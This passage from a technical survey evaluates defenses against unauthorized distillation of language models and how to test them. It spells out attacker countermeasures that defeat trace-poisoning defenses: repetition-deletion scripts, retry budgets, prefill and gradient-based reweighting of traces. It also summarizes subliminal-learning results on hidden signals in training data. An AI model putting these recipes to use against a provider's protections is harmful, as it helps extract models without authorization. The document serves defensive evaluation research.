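Jiang calls them distillation effectiveness and distillation cost. A provider wants both to be low.

| Text the student trained on | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500 score retained | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench | Cost to users, average of three tests |
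|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undistilled) | 68.4 | – | 94.5 | 8.04 | – |
| Undefended | 67.8 | 1.000 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrased, α = 0.3 | 66.0 | 0.973 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.030 |
| Paraphrased, α = 0.7 | 63.4 | 0.935 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.034 |
| Paraphrased, α = 1.0 | 69.4 | 1.024 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 0.070 |
| 5% poisoned | 66.6 | 0.982 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.017 |
| 15% poisoned | 65.6 | 0.968 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.052 |
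| 30% poisoned | 66.6 | 0.982 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.098 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 0.950 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 0.994 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.014 |
| Chain of thought removed | 31.4 | 0.463 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.311 |

Only removing the chain of thought had a large effect, and only on mathematics. The student's MATH-500 score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, so it retained 31.4/67.8 = 0.463 of its score. The teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a relative loss of 1 − 12.6/78.4 = 0.839. The effect looks smaller when averaged over the three tests, with the student retaining 0.811 of its score and the teacher losing 0.311 of its accuracy.

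The reported drop in answer accuracy is odd, because the teacher solved each problem in full before the defense removed the working, so correct final answers should have survived. Jiang attributes the drop to the loss of the reasoning. More likely, the extraction step, which looks for markers such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, often returned the wrong fragment. If so, the student also trained on many wrong answers, and 0.463 exaggerates the effect of hiding the reasoning. With a working extraction step, the drop would be close to zero, although users would still lose all of the working.

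For the other eight defenses, the score retained stayed between 0.930 and 1.026 on every test. Much of that variation is probably noise. Jiang trained one student per defense, and a score of 68% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about two points. On HumanEval+, the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems. Jiang concludes that most defenses of this kind are ineffective even against an attacker who uses no special techniques.

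### Measuring the gain instead of the score

That conclusion is valid only if training on the teacher's undefended text improves the student. On MATH-500, the student's score fell slightly, from 68.4% before distillation to 67.8% after. Jiang reports this in an appendix and calls the benefit of distillation in this setup marginal.

A perfect defense here would leave the student at its starting score of 68.4%, so the score retained would be 68.4/67.8 = 1.01. A useless defense should also give a ratio of about 1. When the student is already capable, most of its score doesn't come from the teacher, so the ratio stays near 1 whatever the defense does.

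A better measure subtracts the undistilled score first. With $L(D, r)$ again as the student's score, let $L(\varnothing, r)$ be the score with the same recipe and no defense, and $L_0(r)$ the score with the same recipe and none of the teacher's text. The share of the gain that the attacker retains is

$$G(D, r) = \frac{L(D, r) - L_0(r)}{L(\varnothing, r) - L_0(r)}.$$

A value of 1 means the defense did not reduce the attacker's gain, and 0 means the student learned nothing useful. A negative value means training on the defended text made the student worse.

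In Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the student scored 0.76% before distillation, about 57% after ordinary training on undefended text, and about 34% after the same training on ADS text. The share of the gain that survived ADS is (34 − 0.76)/(57 − 0.76) = 0.59, almost the same as the plain ratio of 34/57 = 0.60, because the student started near zero. If it had started at 30% with the same two trained scores, the plain ratio would still be 0.60, but the share would be (34 − 30)/(57 − 30) = 0.15, meaning that ADS blocked 85% of the gain instead of 41%.

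The formula breaks down when the undefended gain is close to zero. When DistillGuard tested removing the chain of thought, the student ended up 37 points below where it started, but the formula gives (31.4 − 68.4)/(67.8 − 68.4), or about 62, which would mean that the attacker kept 62 times the available gain. On MT-Bench, where the undefended gain was 0.16 points, the formula gives −1.25 for 5% poisoning and 2.3 for the strongest paraphrasing. No formula can fix this problem, because the experiment cannot show whether the other eight defenses would protect a teacher whose undefended outputs do improve the student.

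Even a moderate gain can leave the share uncertain. On MATH, training on undefended text raised the score of Allouah and colleagues' student from 1% to 15%. Under PoE, the student scored 9.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points over three runs. The share is about 0.56, give or take about 0.2 from the error in the defended score alone. Before testing any defense, a tester should check that the undefended gain is large and, if it is not, choose a weaker student or a stronger teacher. The tester should also report the three raw scores along with the share.

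### Why the same student has different baselines

The share depends heavily on the undistilled score, and papers report different values for it even with the same model and test. Allouah and colleagues give 0.76% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Two other papers, by Savani and colleagues and by Libon and colleagues, show the undistilled score only in graphs, but it must be much higher. In Libon and colleagues' experiments, a student that had lost about 40% of its accuracy to ADS scored only just below the undistilled model, so the undistilled score must be somewhere above 20%.

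None of these papers explains the difference. The most likely cause is a scoring method called answer forcing. When the student has finished writing, the evaluation program adds the words "Final Answer" and the start of an answer box, lets the student write up to 32 more tokens, and grades what it puts in the box. Libon and colleagues score their students this way, following Savani and colleagues. Allouah and colleagues mention answer forcing only when describing how the teacher generated its traces.

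Llama-3.2-3B is a base model with no training in following instructions, so it may solve a problem correctly but not box the answer. Without answer forcing, that solution counts as wrong. After distillation on thousands of boxed answers, the student boxes its answers reliably, so part of the rise from 0.76% to more than 50% may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Comparing it with the question-answer student doesn't separate these effects, because that student learns the format but also learns to skip the working. Scoring the undistilled student with answer forcing would do so.

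The choice of test questions makes a smaller difference. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses answer forcing but tests on GSM8K Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set. A tester should measure the undistilled student's score with the same prompt, questions and scoring used for every other student, rather than copy it from another paper.

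### What accuracy leaves out

Answer forcing makes students easier to compare, but it can hide damage to the text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found this when they applied DOGe to Gemma 3 12B at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the highest strength they could use before the teacher's outputs collapsed. The responses began normally but later degenerated. In one published example, the text turned into a single Chinese character repeated endlessly. A student trained on the unfiltered responses still reached 91% under answer forcing, because the early part of each response was intact.

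So the defense had failed to stop the student and had made the teacher much worse for customers. On 20 GSM8K questions, the average response under DOGe was 1,465 tokens long, compared with 247 without a defense, and generating the responses took more than five times as long. Accuracy doesn't reflect any of this if the evaluation program prompts for a final answer when the response never reached one.

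Counting the failures directly is more informative. At the settings Ngo and Chattopadhyay chose as the best compromise for each defense, 19.5% of responses under ADS had no final answer, compared with 4.9% under DOGe and 1.0% under their own style steering. Repetition loops appeared in 10.4% of responses under ADS, 4.5% under DOGe and 0.5% under style steering.

Answer forcing is still reasonable for students, because an attacker can add the same words when using the finished model. But customers receive the teacher's response as written, so testers should score the teacher without answer forcing, and also report the forced score if they need it to compare with earlier papers.

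Trace rewriting shows the opposite problem, text that becomes too short. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* counts a defense as successful if the student's accuracy falls by more than some margin $\delta$ and the teacher's falls by no more than a small margin $\epsilon$. Replies that contain only the correct answer can meet both conditions. The paper separately requires the rewriting to preserve the quality of the trace, but neither accuracy figure measures that.

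The rewritten GSM8K traces that Allouah and colleagues examined had a median length of two words, which made them close to bare answers, even though the teacher's reported accuracy had risen. A word count is enough to detect a change this large.

A person or a model has to read the traces to judge their quality, because length is only a warning sign. DOGe's responses became longer as they became worse. PoE's traces are often much shorter than the teacher's normal ones because they leave out hesitation and repeated checking, but they usually keep the full argument.

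### Rating the traces

A trace may be hard to learn from simply because it is low quality. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about defenses in general, noting that unnatural or low-quality text is harder to imitate but also less useful to the people the provider wants to serve.

Allouah and colleagues measure the quality of a trace by its auditability, meaning whether a reader could check the reasoning. They give their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the problem, the final answer and the trace, but don't tell it which defense produced the trace. The judge scores the trace from 1 to 5 based on whether each step is recognizable as a step, relevant to the problem, and checkable against the previous step or the problem statement.

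| Score | What the trace looks like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly repeated tokens, garbled text or irrelevant material, with no step that a reader could check |
| 2 | Some reasoning, mixed with so much other material that it is unclear which parts to trust |
| 3 | The main steps are recognizable, but some lack justification or the reader has to skip irrelevant text |
| 4 | Nearly every step is checkable, with minor flaws such as a repeated statement |
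| 5 | Every step is recognizable, relevant and checkable |

The instructions tell the judge to treat long and short traces alike if both are auditable. By this measure, PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on GSM8K and MATH, and stayed much closer to the undefended teacher. The two defenses had similar teacher accuracy in the settings the paper highlights, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

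To check the judge, Allouah and colleagues collected human ratings of 30 traces, ten each from the undefended teacher, PoE and ADS, without revealing which was which. Agreement between the judge and the human ratings was 0.76 on quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On average, the judge's score differed from the human one by 0.40 points, and it was too generous by 0.13 points.

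This is good agreement for a small sample. But the sample has only thirty mathematics traces, so it doesn't show that the judge would do as well on code or legal analysis, and a tester in another field would need new human ratings. The rubric also measures whether a step can be checked, not whether it is correct. A clear argument with a mistake in it can score well, so testers have to report accuracy alongside the rating.

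### A checklist before varying the recipe

1. Score the undistilled student with the same prompt, questions and answer extraction as every other student, including answer forcing if the others use it.
2. Train a student on undefended text, and go on only if its gain over the undistilled student is several times the variation between repeated runs.
3. Train a student on questions and final answers alone, to see how much of that gain depends on the reasoning.
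4. Weaken the undefended teacher to the defended teacher's accuracy by raising the temperature, and train a student on its text. For a defense that edits finished traces, use a harmless edit of similar size.
5. For every new recipe, train one student on undefended text and one without any of the teacher's text.
6. Repeat each training run with several random seeds.
7. Report the raw scores and the share of the gain retained separately for each test, without averaging mathematics, code and conversation together.
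8. Score the teacher's responses as customers would receive them, and confirm by hand that the answer extraction works on defended text.
9. Report the median length of the responses, the share without a final answer and the share with repetition loops, before and after the defense.
10. Have a judge who does not know the defense rate a sample of traces, and compare some of the ratings with those of human readers.

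## Changing the student's model family and size

Once the comparison students are in place, the simplest change to the recipe is to train a different student. The defended text does not depend on the student, so the tester can generate it once and train every student on it. Testing different students matters most for defenses that use a proxy, because the provider has measured the harm only to the proxy and assumes other students will react the same way.

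### Why harm to the proxy may not carry over

ADS uses the proxy's gradients to estimate how harmful each token is. Savani and colleagues note that the weights of two models need not be comparable, so a gradient for one has no direct meaning for the other. The pattern of which tokens do harm and which help can still carry over.

Write $q(v)$ for the probability with which the undefended teacher picks token $v$, $\Delta_P(v)$ for the harm ADS estimates for the proxy, and $\Delta_S(v)$ for the harm the same token would do to the real student. ADS samples from $p_\lambda(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta_P(v)}$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average harm to the student changes at the rate

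$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_\lambda}\big[\Delta_S(v)\big]\Big|_{\lambda = 0} = \mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim q}\big(\Delta_P(v),\, \Delta_S(v)\big).$$

If the student is the proxy, the covariance between their token harms is a variance and can't be negative. If the student's harms are unrelated to the proxy's, the covariance is zero and a mild defense has no effect. Suppose the teacher chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy estimates their harms as −1 and 2. The covariance is 2.16 for a student with the same harms and −2.16 for a student with the two harms swapped. In the swapped case, ADS makes the text better training data for the student.

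The formula describes one training step at a mild setting. At high $\lambda$, ADS produces gibberish, which should harm almost any student. Transfer is therefore most uncertain at the mild settings that a provider could realistically use.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are another obstacle because most model families have their own. ADS and PoE combine the probabilities of teacher and proxy token by token, which requires a shared vocabulary. DOGe has the same requirement, so Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested it with a Gemma teacher and a small Gemma proxy. The real student, however, can have any tokenizer. For example, Qwen2.5 models read the number 384 as three tokens, while Llama 3 models read it as one, so altering a single digit changes one of three tokens for a Qwen2.5 student but the only token for a Llama 3 student.

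For ADS, Ngo and Chattopadhyay paired the same Gemma teacher with a Qwen proxy, and it is unclear how they matched the two vocabularies. If they matched tokens by their position in each vocabulary, they applied the harm estimates to unrelated tokens, and we can learn little about ADS from the comparison.

The student's starting ability also matters because PoE suppresses tokens that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the proxy. A student that is more capable than the proxy may already have learned much of what PoE suppresses, and may lack other things that PoE lets through.

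TARS doesn't use a proxy, but it still needs some form of transfer, because it chooses which sentences to delete partly by the teacher's attention and assumes that these sentences also matter to the student. Hartman and colleagues tested this assumption by running the teacher and the student, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same 128 traces and ranking the sentences by the attention they received from each model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.70 on MATH before the student trained on the teacher's text and 0.78 afterwards. On MMLU it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Most of the agreement therefore existed before distillation, which suggests that similar sentences are important to models from different families. The agreement was weaker at the top of the ranking, where the two models shared only about half of their five highest-scoring sentences.

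### Tests that crossed model families

Most of the original tests used a student from outside the proxy's family, usually pairing a Qwen proxy with a Llama student, as in the main ADS test. Savani and colleagues also tested setups within one family. In one example on MMLU, ADS lowered a student's accuracy from 52% to as low as 40%, while reducing the teacher's accuracy by about 4%. Allouah and colleagues deliberately kept the mismatch between proxy and student.

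The defenses still harmed the students in all of these tests, so they are not merely fitted to the weights of one proxy. But the results don't show how much less they harmed these students than they would harm one from the proxy's family. Measuring that requires training both on the same defended text.

The closest published comparison is in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Two of its proxies were Qwen models and one was a Gemma model. Two of its main students were Llama models, and the third, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is from the same family as one of the proxies. The last two columns below are derived from the paper's scores.

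| Student | Test | Ordinary traces (%) | Rewritten traces (%) | Answers only (%) | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 24.2 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 49.1 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 61.3 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 47% |
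| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 30.5 | 69% |

On GSM8K, all three students lost a similar share of their score. This is weak evidence of transfer, because most of the rewritten GSM8K traces had almost no reasoning left. Every student ended up close to its answers-only score, as one would expect of any model family trained on such text.

On MATH, the Qwen student lost the largest share. This may be because it is related to the proxy, but it also had far more to lose. For Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary traces were worth only 1.7 points more than bare answers, so there was little benefit for any defense to remove.

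The same paper also tested editing traces with gradients from a single Qwen2.5-3B proxy. The method shifted each token's embedding in the direction that raised the proxy's loss, then replaced the token with the one whose embedding was nearest to the shifted one. One variant first added random noise to the proxy's weights so that the edits would depend less on their exact values. Every version harmed students less than the rewriting instructions did. The paper warns that gradient methods may overfit to the proxy, which would explain the result, but it did not investigate the cause.

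There is less evidence for other model families. After Ngo and Chattopadhyay removed looping and unfinished responses, ADS and DOGe harmed Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B about as much as style steering did. Hartman and colleagues found that TARS harmed Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 1B on MATH, and Qwen3-1.7B on DeepMath with a Gemma teacher. None of their three students lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so in that study the task mattered more than the student's family.

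### Style steering on four students

Ngo and Chattopadhyay trained four students on an even mix of their four styles and compared each with the same student trained on ordinary text. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 9% and a little over 11%. On competition problems from MATH, the first two lost about 10% to 12% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.71%. Qwen3-8B generally lost less, roughly 6% to 7%.

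The paper labels these figures as percentage decrements, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original score. Points are more likely, because Ngo and Chattopadhyay call Llama's 5.71% loss significant given its low accuracy on that test, and a relative loss would already account for that. The two readings differ greatly for a weak student. A student that scores 20% would lose more than a quarter of its score if the loss is 5.71 points, but only about one point if the loss is relative.

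The most harmful style depended on the student. On GSM8K, the distractor style, in which the teacher starts working on an irrelevant problem, did the most damage overall and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by up to 32%. The teacher was most accurate in that style. On MATH, the dead-end style did the most harm to most students. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, informal scratchpad prose was more harmful than dead ends on GSM8K and more harmful than any other style on MATH.

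A provider that tuned the mix on Qwen and Phi students would therefore use too little of the style that works best against Llama. An even mix avoids tuning the defense to one student but weakens it. On GSM8K, the even mix harmed Qwen2.5-3B only about a third as much as the distractor style alone.

### Do stronger students lose less?

Published results on student family and size conflict. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that smaller students lost more, both in the main test and when they steered only some of the teacher's responses. But Llama-3.1-8B, which is as large as Qwen3-8B, lost about as much on GSM8K as the smaller students, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

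*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* concludes that stronger students lose more. The table above supports this in percentage points, but the relative losses on GSM8K are nearly equal. The highest-scoring student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has half as many weights as Llama-3.2-3B, so "stronger" doesn't mean larger here. The paper also reports results for two students that were already capable before distillation, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both lost accuracy, and trace rewriting harmed them more than ADS or DOGe did.

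The disagreement may come from the type of damage each defense does. Text with the reasoning removed teaches a student to answer without working through the problem. A capable student can learn this as easily as a weak one, and it loses more performance as a result. Jiang's capable 7B student, for example, lost more than half of its MATH-500 score this way, although faulty answer extraction may have exaggerated the drop. Style steering surrounds a correct solution with digressions, and a capable student may be better at learning the solution despite them. Testing this explanation would require running both defenses on the same range of students.

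If students are ranked by points lost, the strong ones will tend to rank as most affected simply because they had more points to lose. The share of the gain retained, $G$, corrects for this, but only if the tester has measured each student's score without distillation.

### Changing the proxy's size

The provider can also change its proxy. Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3B proxy in their GSM8K experiments with a 1.5B model from the same family, keeping the teacher and the Llama-3.2-3B student. The table compares these results with those from the original proxy. A passive student weights all traces equally, while the adaptive student here gives more weight to useful ones.

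| Defense | Proxy | Strength | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 3B | λ = 0.052 | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 |
| ADS | 1.5B | λ = 0.052 | 21.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ADS | 1.5B | λ = 0.027 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 51.7 |
| PoE | 3B | γ = 0.65 | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 |
| PoE | 1.5B | γ = 0.65 | 78.0 | 45.2 | 52.9 |

With the smaller proxy at the old $\lambda$ of 0.052, the student scored only 1%, but the teacher's accuracy had also collapsed, so the student had little to learn from it and the provider had little worth selling. After Allouah and colleagues retuned $\lambda$, the passive student scored about 5 points higher than with the 3B proxy, and the adaptive student scored about the same.

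PoE remained usable without retuning, but the smaller proxy lowered the teacher's accuracy and raised the student's, both of which make the defense worse. Allouah and colleagues give no error ranges for the 1.5B results, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The old $\lambda$ was probably too strong because of the scale of the proxy's gradients. A less capable proxy tends to have a higher loss and steeper gradients, so the same $\lambda$ affects the teacher more. Here the smaller proxy needed about half the old $\lambda$. Differences in gradient scale may also explain why $\lambda$ varies so much between papers.

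The same $\lambda$ can have a mild effect in one setup and a ruinous one in another, so testers who compare proxies or defenses should tune each one until the teacher reaches the same accuracy before comparing students. Some defenses, such as TARS, don't change the teacher's accuracy at any strength, so testers can match the quality rating of the traces instead. When only the student changes, $\lambda$ should stay fixed, because every student has to train on the same text.

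### Signals that only related models pick up

Text can also carry a signal that affects some models and not others. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain numbers, leaving no reference to owls, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

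The preference generally did not pass to students that started from a different model. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. The researchers also proved that a single small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

ADS could produce signals of this kind because it chooses tokens for their effect on one set of weights. Harm that depended entirely on those weights would affect the proxy but not a Llama student. Llama students are also harmed, so some of the harm must be more general, and likely comes from wrong steps and garbled words. The experiments on owls and numbers measure preferences rather than mathematical skill, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the harm is specific to the weights.

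A tester can estimate how much of the defense's effect is specific to the proxy by training two students on the same ADS text, one starting from the proxy's exact weights and one from another family. If the first loses a much larger share of its gain, much of the effect is specific to the proxy. The first student can't be replaced by just any model from the proxy's family. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, for example, have different numbers of weights, so they can't start from the same weights.

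### From small students to large ones

The students in these papers have between 1 and 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, from one of the companies that Anthropic accused, has 671 billion. Results on small students are direct evidence about an attacker who wants a small, cheap model, but we can only guess from them what would happen if an attacker trained a large one.

Some of a defense's harm should carry over to students of any size. If the defense has removed the reasoning from the traces, a large student cannot learn it from them either. Harm that depends on a 3B proxy's estimates is less certain to carry over, because different tokens may be difficult for a model 200 times larger. A large student is also better at mathematics before training, so GSM8K traces may not improve it even without a defense. The tester would then need harder problems and a teacher that still outperforms the student.

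*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* replaced its 7B teacher with a 120B one and kept the same rewriter. The defense still worked, but less well. The Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 54.5% to 19.9% with the 120B teacher, compared with 57.7% to 8.6% with the 7B teacher.

Testers who can't train a very large student can look for a trend by training several sizes from one family on the same text. If the share of the gain retained rises with size, the result for the largest student tested probably understates what a bigger one would retain. If the share is flat between 3 and 8 billion weights, the defense has passed a useful check, but the result may not hold for a student with hundreds of billions.

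### Choosing a minimal set of students

Four students are enough to separate the effect of family from that of size. For a defense with a Qwen2.5-3B proxy, the set could be:

| | Proxy's family | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| About the proxy's size | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Larger | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |

Comparing students across a row shows the effect of model family, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of size. The first student is the proxy, which is the easiest case for the defense. If the defense fails there, either the harm estimate doesn't hold over a full training run or the code has a bug, and testing the other three students would be premature. For a defense without a proxy, the teacher's family replaces the proxy's.

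Each student needs one training run on defended text and one on undefended text. With four students and three random seeds, that makes 24 runs. Measuring the students' scores before distillation requires no training. The tester should tune the learning rate separately for each student on undefended text, since a rate that suits a 3B model may be poor for an 8B one. If a student gains little from undefended text, the tester should replace it or give it a different test. This would apply to Llama-3.2-1B on MATH.

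If the budget allows a fifth student, it should be the largest and most capable model the tester can train, even with a single seed. Because the attacker chooses the student, the provider should judge the defense by the student that retained the largest share of its gain rather than by the average.

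## Filtering, reweighting and asking again

An attacker who has chosen a student can still decide how to treat the teacher's text. A short cleaning script needs the fewest resources and runs on the attacker's own machines. Asking the teacher again requires more calls, and working out which traces help the student requires trusted examples and extra computation. Two groups of researchers have tried these treatments on ADS, using the teacher, proxy and student from its main test.

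### Deleting repeated passages

Libon and colleagues gave their attacker 5,231 GSM8K prompts and, at first, one call per prompt. They used Savani and colleagues' training settings and ran ADS at five strengths, from λ = 0.0553 to λ = 0.107. At the highest strength, the teacher answers about 70% of the questions correctly, roughly 20 percentage points lower than without a defense. They treated this as the largest loss of accuracy a provider could accept.

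ADS scatters stray words through the text and often sends the teacher into a loop. Once the teacher has written a nonsense word several times, another copy becomes the most likely continuation, and the loop can run until the reply reaches its maximum length. In one published trace, the teacher correctly calculates that a man named Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then writes "xD" on line after line.

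The cleaning script, called repetition deletion, goes through each trace three times. On each pass it makes three changes:

- It shortens any run of five or more identical characters to a single character.
- It deletes any line that is identical to the line before it.
- It reduces a repeated sequence of up to six tokens to one copy.

Larry's trace loses the column of "xD" but keeps all its working. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer or which defense the provider uses.

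Without cleaning, students trained on the more strongly defended text scored below the undistilled student. When the attacker deleted repetition from the text before training, the students scored above the undistilled student at all five defense strengths. The attacker had the same access as in the original ADS test, so that test overstated the protection.

Libon and colleagues compared several other ways to clean the text. In one, GPT-4o mini marked tokens for deletion but could not write anything, so it could not add reasoning of its own. When this was combined with repetition deletion, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost to ADS. Having the student model rephrase the traces did similarly well at the strengths a provider could use. Inserting phrases such as "hmm" and "let me think", to restore the kind of self-talk that PART removes, added little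 to repetition deletion.

Deleting tokens with high perplexity, meaning those a model predicts poorly, made things worse. In a problem about a tennis player named Ralph, the filter deleted "Ralph starts" from the first sentence and kept part of a digression about winter in Wisconsin. A name at the start of a sentence is harder to predict than the words of a fluent digression, even one that has nothing to do with the problem.

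### Asking again on a fixed budget

An attacker who knows the right answers can ask again whenever the teacher gets one wrong. With 5,231 calls for 5,231 prompts, each retry leaves another prompt unasked. Libon and colleagues tested limits of one, two and three retries per prompt and cleaned all the traces with repetition deletion. The students did about as well as those trained without retries.

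If the teacher has an 80% chance of answering any prompt correctly, 5,231 calls produce about 4,185 correct traces, however the attacker divides them among the prompts. Without retries, the attacker also gets about 1,046 wrong traces. If the attacker retries each wrong answer once, the calls cover only about 4,359 prompts, and about 174 of the final traces are wrong. So retries on a fixed budget mostly remove wrong traces, and Libon and colleagues found that discarding wrong traces helped only marginally. In practice, the prompts that need a retry are harder than average, so a retry is less likely to succeed than a call on a fresh prompt.

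### What a larger budget buys

An attacker with more calls than prompts no longer has to choose between correct answers and coverage. Libon and colleagues tested budgets of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the number of prompts. They allowed up to two retries at a time and deleted repetition throughout. If calls remained after the attacker had gone through all the prompts, it started retrying again from the top of the list.

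The student's accuracy rose steadily with the budget. At the three weakest settings, with twice the original budget (10,462 calls), the student did almost as well as one trained on temperature-sampled text. This is close to normal learning, because temperature sampling barely harms students in this range. Allowing one retry at a time worked about as well as allowing two. At the strongest setting tested, which is well beyond what a provider could use, extra calls made almost no difference because the teacher rarely produced a clean or correct trace.

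The researchers also ran the retries on temperature-sampled text, but this had almost no effect on the student. The retries therefore helped by undoing the damage from ADS.

Doubling the call budget is cheap on a benchmark but may not be in a real campaign. An attacker with five million prompts would need five million more calls, each adding to the bill and the risk of a ban. ADS would therefore protect a provider better if rate limits and account bans deterred retries. Testers who allow only one call per prompt are assuming that these measures already deter them.

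### The matched-utility budget

The tester still has to decide how many retries to allow. Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget, which gives the attacker as many calls as an honest user would need to get a correct answer to every prompt. They reason that ADS makes the teacher wrong more often for everyone, so honest users will have to ask again, and the provider can't assume that an attacker will ask less often.

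If each reply to prompt $i$ has an independent chance $p_i$ of being correct, a user needs $1/p_i$ calls on average. For $D$ prompts, the matched-utility budget is then

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

The average number of calls a user needs to get a correct answer depends on how the teacher's accuracy varies across prompts, as well as on its average accuracy. If a teacher is 70% accurate on every prompt, the user needs an average of 1.43 calls per prompt. If it is 95% accurate on half of the prompts and 45% accurate on the other half, its average accuracy is still 70%, but the user needs 1.64 calls. Hard prompts raise the number of calls, and a prompt that the teacher never gets right would make it infinite.

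Libon and colleagues stopped at 16 attempts per prompt and averaged only over the prompts that the teacher had solved by then. At the five usable strengths, the teacher solved more than 90% of prompts, and the true budget is somewhat higher than their estimate because the average leaves out the unsolved ones. At λ = 0.182, the teacher solved only 67% of prompts within 16 attempts. At such strengths, even the underestimate was more than four calls per prompt.

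With the matched-utility budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger of the five settings. The researchers estimated this by interpolating between the budgets they had tested, without training separate students. The provider faces a tradeoff, because a higher λ does more harm to a student that gets one reply per prompt but also makes honest users retry more, which increases the number of calls the budget allows the attacker.

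The argument depends on honest users knowing when an answer is wrong. A programmer whose code fails its tests will ask again, but someone who asks because they don't know the answer will often accept the first reply. ADS then causes an undetected mistake instead of an extra call. The matched-utility budget is therefore a sensible default for tasks where users can check the answers, and harder to justify for other tasks.

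### Supplying the first word

Some interfaces let the caller write the opening of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Libon and colleagues repeated the budget experiment but started every reply with the word "First". The student gained about 5 more percentage points at every budget. With the larger budgets, it almost fully recovered at all five strengths.

The ADS formula helps to explain why one word matters so much. Suppose the teacher prefers token $a$ to token $b$. ADS makes $b$ the likelier of the two only if

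$$\lambda\,\big(\widehat{\Delta}(b) - \widehat{\Delta}(a)\big) \;>\; \frac{1}{\tau} \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

At a temperature of 1, if the teacher gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the right side is 0.22, and a small difference in estimated harm is enough. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the right side is 4.6. ADS therefore changes the text mainly where the teacher is unsure. Libon and colleagues found that after a plausible first word, the teacher was more certain about the rest of the reply, and ADS changed the teacher's most likely token less often.

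DeepSeek's interface offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A tester should include prefill whenever the provider's interface allows it.

### Giving useful traces more weight

The adaptive student of Allouah and colleagues queries the teacher once per prompt and keeps every trace unchanged. It changes only the training, which gives more weight to traces that help the student more at the task.

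To measure how much a trace helps, the attacker sets aside some trusted examples of the task and computes the student's loss on them, $\ell(\theta)$. It then gives each trace $y$ for prompt $x$ a value score, which is the harm estimate from ADS with the sign reversed, applied to a whole trace:

$$v(x, y) = -\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big\rangle.$$

The value score $v$ is positive if training on the trace moves the student's weights in a direction that improves its performance on the trusted examples, and negative if it worsens it. The attacker has an advantage over the provider because it can compute the score on the real student instead of a proxy.

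The training program then gives each trace in a batch the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favor useful traces. At $\beta = 0$ the student is passive. Allouah and colleagues used 0.5. With that setting, three traces with invented scores of 2, 0 and −4 would get weights of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, where a passive student would give each a third. The program recomputes the scores at every training step, because a trace that helps the student early on may have little left to teach it later.

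Allouah and colleagues derive the exponential form from a game between provider and attacker. The attacker wants training text with the highest average value but can't move too far from the text the provider released, as measured by KL divergence. The best choice is to multiply the probability of each trace by $e^{\beta v}$. The provider has the opposite aim and a similar limit, so its best choice is to multiply the probabilities of the undefended teacher by $e^{-\lambda v}$. Putting the two together gives

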